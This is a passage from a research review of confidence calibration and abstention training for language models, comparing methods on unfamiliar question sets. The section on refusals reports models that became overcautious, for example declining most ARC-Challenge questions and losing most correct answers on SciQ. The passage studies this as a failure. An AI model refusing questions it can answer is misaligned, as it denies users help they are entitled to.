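The correction lost much of its benefit on new sets. For token probabilities in mathematics, a correction fitted on one set made calibration on the other worse than no correction. The learned score transferred better, though in mathematics it was only slightly better than the uncorrected probability. A developer can redo the calibration once users start asking about a new field, because doing so doesn't require correct answers.

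That remedy doesn't work for misconceptions. Among answers given confidence C,

|accuracy − C| ≤ |agreement − C| + |accuracy − agreement|

More ungraded questions shrink the first term on the right but not the second. If low-entropy answers in the new field agree 95% of the time but are right 60% of the time, the method will assign them about 95% confidence no matter how many questions it uses. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can inherit such errors.

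### Training for higher entropy

Another approach is to change the model so that its calibration depends less on the subject. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the weakness that Ovadia and colleagues found. For Llama-3.1 on multiple-choice questions, fitting a temperature on similar questions cut calibration error from 0.178 to 0.022, but fitting it on different data raised the error to 0.251.

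The CALM method gives each token its own temperature and offset and adjusts them during training through bilevel optimization, which nests one problem inside another. The inner problem is to train the model to predict right answers with the current temperatures and offsets. The outer problem is to choose temperatures and offsets that raise the entropy of the model's predictions on held-out questions, which requires no right answers. The idea is that models trained on human preferences are usually overconfident, so higher entropy should bring their confidence closer to their accuracy.

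The next table shows calibration error on multiple-choice questions after training on general instructions.

| Model | Original | Temperature scaling | CALM | Accuracy before / after CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 66.8% / 64.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 44.7% / 45.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 59.7% / 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 59.8% / 51.6% |

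CALM reduced the error on all four models, though Mistral's accuracy fell by 8.2 points. In a test with free-form answers, which used different sets of factual questions for training and testing, CALM lowered the average error from 0.085 to 0.067.

It is less clear that CALM's calibration carries over between subjects. When Jin and colleagues used CALM to train models on multiple-choice questions like those in the test, calibration error was 0.175 for Llama and 0.253 for Mistral, much higher than after training on general instructions. With the general training, CALM may simply have lowered confidence by about the right amount for the unfamiliar test questions. Raising entropy would make calibration worse when a model is already underconfident, as Kamath and colleagues' model was on SQuAD.

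The main results measure calibration error and accuracy but not how well confidence ranks answers, so they don't show whether CALM could distinguish the two fields in the misconception example.

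## What tests on unfamiliar questions have found

Papers on calibrated refusal often test their models on question sets not used in training. The table lists the main results, including those from *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026), which extended RLCR by having the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

| Method and model | Trained on | Unfamiliar test | Measure | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
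|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 6 sets | ECE / AUROC | 0.37 / 0.50 | 0.46 / 0.50 |
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 6 sets | ECE / AUROC | 0.03 / 0.69 | 0.21 / 0.68 |
| Correctness reward, Qwen2.5-7B | mathematics | 5 sets | ECE / AUROC | 0.26 / 0.47 | 0.49 / 0.52 |
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | mathematics | 5 sets | ECE / AUROC | 0.10 / 0.67 | 0.25 / 0.60 |
| RL-ARC, Qwen2.5-7B | mathematics | 6 sets | ECE / AUROC | 0.18 / 0.60 | 0.16 / 0.54 |
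| Brier reward, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | TriviaQA, NaturalQuestions | GSM8K | ECE / AUROC | 0.16 / 0.83 | 0.33 / 0.67 |
| Entropy target, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | TriviaQA, NaturalQuestions | GSM8K | ECE / AUROC | 0.07 / 0.82 | 0.03 / 0.67 |
| CALIBER, 7B | mathematics | SimpleQA | ECE / AUROC | 0.03 / 0.81 | 0.30 / 0.67 |
| CALIBER, 30B | mathematics | SimpleQA | ECE / AUROC | 0.02 / 0.80 | 0.40 / 0.67 |
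| R-Tuning, Llama-3-8B | Pararel | TriviaQA | F1_rel | 79.0 | 49.5 |
| SE-Tuning, Llama-3-8B | Pararel | TriviaQA | F1_rel | 76.6 | 47.7 |
| GRPO-SE, Llama-3-8B | Pararel | TriviaQA | F1_rel | 73.9 | 65.0 |
| FiSCoRe, Llama-3-8B | Pararel | TriviaQA | F1_rel | 74.3 | 70.8 |
| KARL, Llama-3.1-8B | NaturalQuestions | BioASQ | right / wrong / declined | 42.7% / 16.7% / 40.6% | 57.7% / 9.5% / 32.8% |

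Calibration error usually rose on unfamiliar questions, but it fell for RL-ARC and the entropy target. The outcome depends heavily on which questions the researchers chose, as RLCR's results on individual question sets show.

### Confidence that moves too little

Damani and colleagues used RLCR to train Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, then tested the model on six other datasets, including CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday life. The model's average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.21 includes both overconfidence and underconfidence.

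| Test set | RLCR accuracy | RLCR AUROC | RLCR ECE | ECE with correctness reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.88 |

On CommonsenseQA, the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.30. It was right 91.3% of the time, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of that error, and the rest must come from underconfidence. On SimpleQA, its ECE was 0.34. It was right 12.1% of the time, so underconfidence can account for at most 0.12 of that error, which means the model was mostly overconfident. A single confidence cut-off would therefore tend to withhold too many answers on CommonsenseQA and too few on SimpleQA.

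A model that matched RLCR's accuracy on each set but always stated 62% confidence (RLCR's accuracy on HotpotQA) would have an average ECE of 0.24, only slightly worse than RLCR's 0.21. Most of RLCR's advantage over the correctness reward could therefore come from stating moderate numbers instead of 85–100%. RLCR's average AUROC of 0.68 is better evidence that it learned something transferable, since a constant confidence would give 0.50. Its average Brier score was also better, at 0.21 against 0.25 for the constant.

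Damani and colleagues also checked whether the model's confidence in competing answers to one question added up to more than 100%. On HotpotQA the totals stayed close to 100%. On unfamiliar datasets they exceeded 100%, though by less than after training with the correctness reward.

Other researchers have found the same pattern, including with other models. In the original study, RLCR had an ECE of 0.54 on SimpleQA after training on mathematics. Finlay and colleagues reran a version of RLCR on two other models and got 0.55 and 0.44. Lee and Lee repeated the HotpotQA training on Qwen2.5-7B and found an ECE of 0.07 on familiar questions and 0.20 on unfamiliar ones, close to the original 0.03 and 0.21. Their AUROC on unfamiliar questions was 0.57, lower than in the original study, but the two studies used different test sets, so the difference may not come from training.

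RLCR's ranking survived the change of questions better than that of a separate model trained to judge answers. The table gives AUROC for both.

| Study and training | RLCR: familiar / unfamiliar | Separate judge: familiar / unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.66 / 0.58 |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | 0.67 / 0.60 | 0.78 / 0.55 |
| Lee and Lee, mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.58 / 0.54 | 0.72 / 0.51 |
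| Lee and Lee, mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 0.76 / 0.66 | 0.83 / 0.57 |

The judge was better on familiar questions in three of the four cases and worse on unfamiliar ones in all four. A learned score with a cut-off may therefore work well on the questions it was fitted to but still need new graded examples for each new subject. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR transfers better because one model both solves the problem and judges the solution, and because its confidence has to keep adapting as its answers improve. They didn't test either explanation separately.

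Training can also make the answers themselves less accurate. When Damani and colleagues fine-tuned the model on written analyses before applying RLCR to mathematics, its accuracy on unfamiliar sets was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the fine-tuning. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt that told it not to write arbitrary numbers for non-mathematical questions raised accuracy to 49.8%.

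### Lower confidence or better judgment

RL-ARC adds a penalty to RLCR's reward. If q is the model's confidence in its answer and s its confidence in its reasoning, the penalty is

λ₁(q − s)² for a right answer

λ₂s² for a wrong answer

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each part. The idea is that a model should be confident in an answer only if it also trusts the reasoning behind it.

With both parts active, the model no longer maximizes its expected reward by reporting its confidence honestly. For example, if λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1 and an answer has a 50% chance of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states 40% confidence in the answer and 20% in the reasoning. This downward bias helps correct overconfidence but worsens results when the model would already be underconfident, as RLCR was on CommonsenseQA.

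Lee and Lee trained three models on mathematics and tested them on six sets of factual and reasoning questions:

| Model | RLCR: accuracy / ECE / AUROC | RL-ARC: accuracy / ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.0% / 0.20 / 0.54 | 47.3% / 0.16 / 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.0% / 0.22 / 0.66 | 51.6% / 0.17 / 0.69 |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 42.1% / 0.28 / 0.64 | 43.3% / 0.19 / 0.64 |

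Expected calibration error (ECE) fell on all three models, but ranking (AUROC) improved only on Qwen3-8B. A test on Qwen2.5-7B suggests this is because the calibration gain came from the penalty for wrong answers, which pushes stated confidence down. With only that penalty, ECE was 0.15 and AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.21 and 0.55 with only the penalty for right answers.

The bias in the formula can't be the whole explanation, because under the penalty for wrong answers alone, the model still earns the highest expected reward by reporting its actual confidence in the answer. The model writes both numbers in one response, so lowering one may also lower the other. Whatever the cause, RL-ARC made the Qwen2.5 model less overconfident but no better at identifying which unfamiliar questions it had answered correctly.

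### What a low calibration error proves

Jenane and colleagues tested their entropy-trained model on GSM8K's word problems. Its ECE was 3.15%, compared with 33.28% for the model trained with a Brier reward, but the two models' AUROCs were nearly the same, at 66.7% and 66.9%.

For example, suppose a model's answers fall into two equal groups, with 67% right in the first and 33% in the second. If the model states 67% confidence for the first group and 33% for the second, its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.67. If it states 100% and 66% instead, its ECE rises to 0.33 but its AUROC is still 0.67.

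Calibration matters in this example if a developer has no graded word problems. With a 75% cut-off, the calibrated model withholds every answer, as it should, while the overconfident one shows its answers in the first group, a third of which are wrong. But even with perfect calibration, no cut-off can raise accuracy above 67%. If the developer can grade some word problems, rescaling fixes the overconfident model's confidence scores, and the calibrated model loses its advantage.

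Most of the improvement in ranking didn't carry over to GSM8K. Compared with the untrained model with a written reflection, training with the entropy target raised AUROC by 0.15 on familiar questions but by less than 0.05 on GSM8K.

The low ECE could also be partly luck. Jenane and colleagues converted entropy into a probability using TriviaQA and NaturalQuestions, and they don't report how often the model was right on GSM8K. If its error rate there happened to be close to its usual stated uncertainty, it could have a low ECE without adjusting to the new subject. That kind of coincidence explains the correctness-reward model's ECE of 0.09 on CommonsenseQA. That model stated 85–100% confidence on every set, and about 91% of its CommonsenseQA answers were right. One of Damani and colleagues' separate judges had an ECE of 0.06 on SimpleQA and 0.63 on GSM8K.

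The GSM8K result is promising evidence about the level of the model's confidence, but only on one question set. It gives no reason to prefer entropy to a Brier reward for choosing which answers to withhold. Testing the same model on several unfamiliar sets where its accuracy differs widely would show whether its confidence rises and falls with its accuracy.

### When almost every answer is wrong

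Finlay and colleagues trained their models on mathematics and tested them on three other sets of questions. They chose each checkpoint using only mathematics problems, so checkpoint selection did not inflate these results as it did those on familiar questions. The table gives ECE and AUROC for the confidence the models stated after answering.

| Test set | 7B: RLCR | 7B: CALIBER | 30B: RLCR | 30B: CALIBER |
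|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.149 / 0.601 | 0.093 / 0.585 | 0.130 / 0.618 | 0.025 / 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 0.161 / 0.814 | 0.082 / 0.809 | 0.144 / 0.808 | 0.111 / 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 0.546 / 0.655 | 0.296 / 0.669 | 0.437 / 0.670 | 0.399 / 0.673 |

CALIBER had a lower ECE than RLCR in all six comparisons, and on the larger model it also ranked answers better. That model's accuracy on GPQA fell from 54.0% before calibration training to 42.8% with RLCR, but rose to 58.0% with CALIBER.

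On SimpleQA, the hardest case, both CALIBER models got only about 5% of the questions right. Yet the 30B model's accuracy and ECE imply that its average confidence was at least 35%. If it had stated 0% confidence on every question, its ECE would have been 0.05.

A confidence cut-off can't easily make such a model's answers reliable. The model gives 19 wrong answers for every right one, so for even half of the answers shown to be right, a right answer would have to be 19 times as likely as a wrong one to pass the cut-off. With an AUROC of 0.67, that is implausible over much of the range. The best policy on SimpleQA is to decline nearly everything, but a model can adopt it only if it recognises that the whole set is beyond its knowledge. Size alone didn't make models better at this, since the larger model was better calibrated than the smaller one on GPQA but worse on SimpleQA.

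These tests also help settle whether CALIBER's stated confidence before and after reasoning needs different targets. Swapping the targets made little difference to the 7B model on mathematics, but on unfamiliar questions it raised ECE from 0.093 to 0.123 on GPQA, from 0.082 to 0.128 on TriviaQA and from 0.296 to 0.529 on SimpleQA. Both 7B versions had 400 warm-up steps, so the training schedule, which complicated the comparison on the larger model, can't explain these gaps.

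Finlay and colleagues suggest that estimating a question's difficulty before attempting it makes a model more sensitive to changes in subject and format. On unfamiliar question sets, the 7B model's confidence changed only slightly after it answered, rising by an average of 5.0 percentage points when the answer was right and falling by an average of 3.6 when it was wrong.

### Refusals that spread too far

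Models trained to decline can fail in the other direction, by refusing questions they could answer. An and Xu trained models on Pararel and tested them on three other sets of factual questions. The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct were:

| Method | TriviaQA: F1_rel / right | NaturalQuestions: F1_rel / right | SciQ: F1_rel / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | not applicable / 68.4% | not applicable / 37.1% | not applicable / 65.3% |
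| R-Tuning | 49.5 / 26.3% | 43.5 / 10.8% | 39.5 / 14.6% |
| SE-Tuning | 47.7 / 24.0% | 40.0 / 9.4% | 31.0 / 9.2% |
| GRPO-SE | 65.0 / 47.3% | 49.5 / 13.0% | 57.0 / 46.4% |
| FiSCoRe | 70.8 / 61.7% | 61.3 / 21.7% | 62.3 / 52.4% |

R-Tuning had the best F1_rel on Pararel but lost most of the original model's correct answers on other datasets. SE-Tuning reduced the share of correct answers from 65.3% to 9.2% on SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

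GRPO-SE and SE-Tuning use the same entropy labels, so GRPO-SE's better results are evidence for reinforcement learning over imitation of fixed refusals. FiSCoRe did better still on all three sets, and the two methods also ranked first and second, with FiSCoRe ahead, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. An and Xu attribute FiSCoRe's lead to its use of agreement for each answer instead of entropy for the whole question. FiSCoRe also gives correct answers a separate large reward, which may explain part of the difference.

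A model can get a high score for declining even if it refuses too many questions. On NaturalQuestions, R-Tuning and FiSCoRe had almost equal F1_abs scores, 72.0 and 72.5, although FiSCoRe gave twice as many right answers. A model that declined every question would have scored 77.2.

Entropy added little to UALIGN on the question sets that supplied its training data, but Xue and colleagues found that it helped more on other question sets. Disagreement among samples may still signal a gap in the model's knowledge when the subject is new and success rates from training questions are of little use.

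Changes of format can be as disruptive as changes of subject. Gao and colleagues trained models on NaturalQuestions, then tested them on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, and ARC-Challenge, which has multiple-choice science questions. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Training | BioASQ: right / wrong / declined | ARC-Challenge: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% / 43.9% / 0.3% | 81.7% / 18.0% / 0.3% |
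| R-Tuning | 27.9% / 6.5% / 65.6% | 10.3% / 1.9% / 87.8% |
| Fixed ternary reward | 39.0% / 4.0% / 57.0% | 71.9% / 10.0% / 18.1% |
| KARL | 57.7% / 9.5% / 32.8% | 80.0% / 10.9% / 9.1% |

A model trained with R-Tuning declined 87.8% of the questions in ARC-Challenge and answered 84% of the rest correctly. Before this training, the model answered nearly every question and was right 82% of the time, so its choice of which questions to decline was hardly better than random.

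KARL did much better, cutting wrong answers on BioASQ from 43.9% to 9.5% and slightly raising the number of right ones. The model trained with the ternary reward made fewer errors but gave 18.7 fewer right answers per hundred questions, which is worthwhile only if avoiding one error is worth more than about 3.4 right answers.

However, training on trivia can produce too few refusals on one kind of reasoning problem and too many on another. After KARL training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined only 2.3% of ARC-Challenge questions, and its wrong answers barely fell, from 11.1% to 10.5%. The KARL-trained Llama model declined 1.3% of GSM8K problems and still got 12.6% wrong. With the ternary reward, Llama declined 28.1% of the questions in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and its accuracy fell from 64.3% to 53.4%.

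### How unfamiliar the questions were

These tests are usually called "out of distribution", but some use questions much further from the training data than others. Pararel, TriviaQA and NaturalQuestions all ask for short facts, so moving from one to another is a fairly small step. Moving from trivia to word problems is a larger one, and moving from mathematics to SimpleQA changes the subject, the kind of reasoning and the difficulty. All these datasets are public, so some of their questions may also have been in a model's pretraining data.

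Difficulty matters most for safety, because a policy learned on easy questions can be overconfident on hard ones. KARL's tests on factual questions used sets that were easier than its training set. The original Llama got 38.7% of the training set, NaturalQuestions, right, compared with 55.8% of BioASQ, 71.6% of TriviaQA and 81.7% of ARC-Challenge. KARL's low error rates on these three easier sets therefore don't show that it would decline enough on questions harder than those in training.

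The results on "familiar" questions weren't all measured the same way. RLCR's ECE of 0.03 comes from HotpotQA questions that included both needed paragraphs. On held-out questions with paragraphs missing, as in training, its ECE was 0.08 and its AUROC 0.80. Against these results, the loss of calibration on unfamiliar sets is somewhat smaller than against the headline figures, and the loss of ranking ability is considerably larger. Lee and Lee counted competition problems such as AIME as familiar to a model trained on ordinary mathematics problems. That may be why their RLCR model was no better calibrated on familiar questions than on unfamiliar ones.

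The main results also come without an estimate of how much they would change if the training were repeated. Damani and colleagues give margins of error, but these reflect only the choice of test questions. RLCR's AUROC on GPQA is 0.55 ± 0.05, a range that includes chance (0.50). Some of the results of Terven and colleagues and of Saeed and colleagues changed from one training run to the next, so a gap of a few points between two methods may mean little. The collapse of R-Tuning and SE-Tuning, however, is too large and too consistent across several test sets and two model families to dismiss.

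Most of these models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the largest has 30 billion. Leading models contain far more knowledge, so they get different questions wrong. CALIBER's mixed results at two model sizes give little basis for predicting whether leading models' confidence would transfer better to unfamiliar questions.

### Questions that have no answer

All the test sets above have questions with known answers. Users also ask questions that nobody could answer from the information given, and sample disagreement may not reveal these. Suppose a user writes, "A shop sells pens for $2 each. How much did Maria pay?" The number of pens is missing. If the model always assumes one pen, it answers "$2" ten times out of ten, with an entropy of 0. FiSCoRe's agreement reward would then favor marking that answer "sure".

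Rewards based on correctness can teach a model to handle such a question if the developer includes it in training and counts every price as wrong. KARL would then reward the model for declining, and RLCR would lower its confidence towards 0. Training only on answerable questions does not teach this. *AbstentionBench* tests for this weakness, and Damani and colleagues cite it as evidence that training models to reason often makes them worse at abstaining.

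In *Abstain-R1*, Zhai, Liang and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on questions that can be answered and questions that lack necessary information. The model was rewarded for answering the first kind correctly. For the second kind, the reward depended on declining and on correctly explaining what was missing. In the pens example, "I need to know how many she bought" would earn credit for both, while "I can't answer that" would earn credit only for declining.

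This reward targets a weakness that entropy and agreement share, because it doesn't depend on whether the model's guesses differ. But it requires a developer to know what each training question lacks. On three test sets, Zhai and colleagues found that the model declined and explained itself much better than before training, while still performing well on answerable questions. On unanswerable ones, it was competitive with DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model from early 2025.

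The experiment covers questions that are clear but incomplete. *Abstain-R1* leaves open-ended requests, other languages and tool use to future work. Tools would change the right response, because a model that can look up the missing fact should do so before declining.
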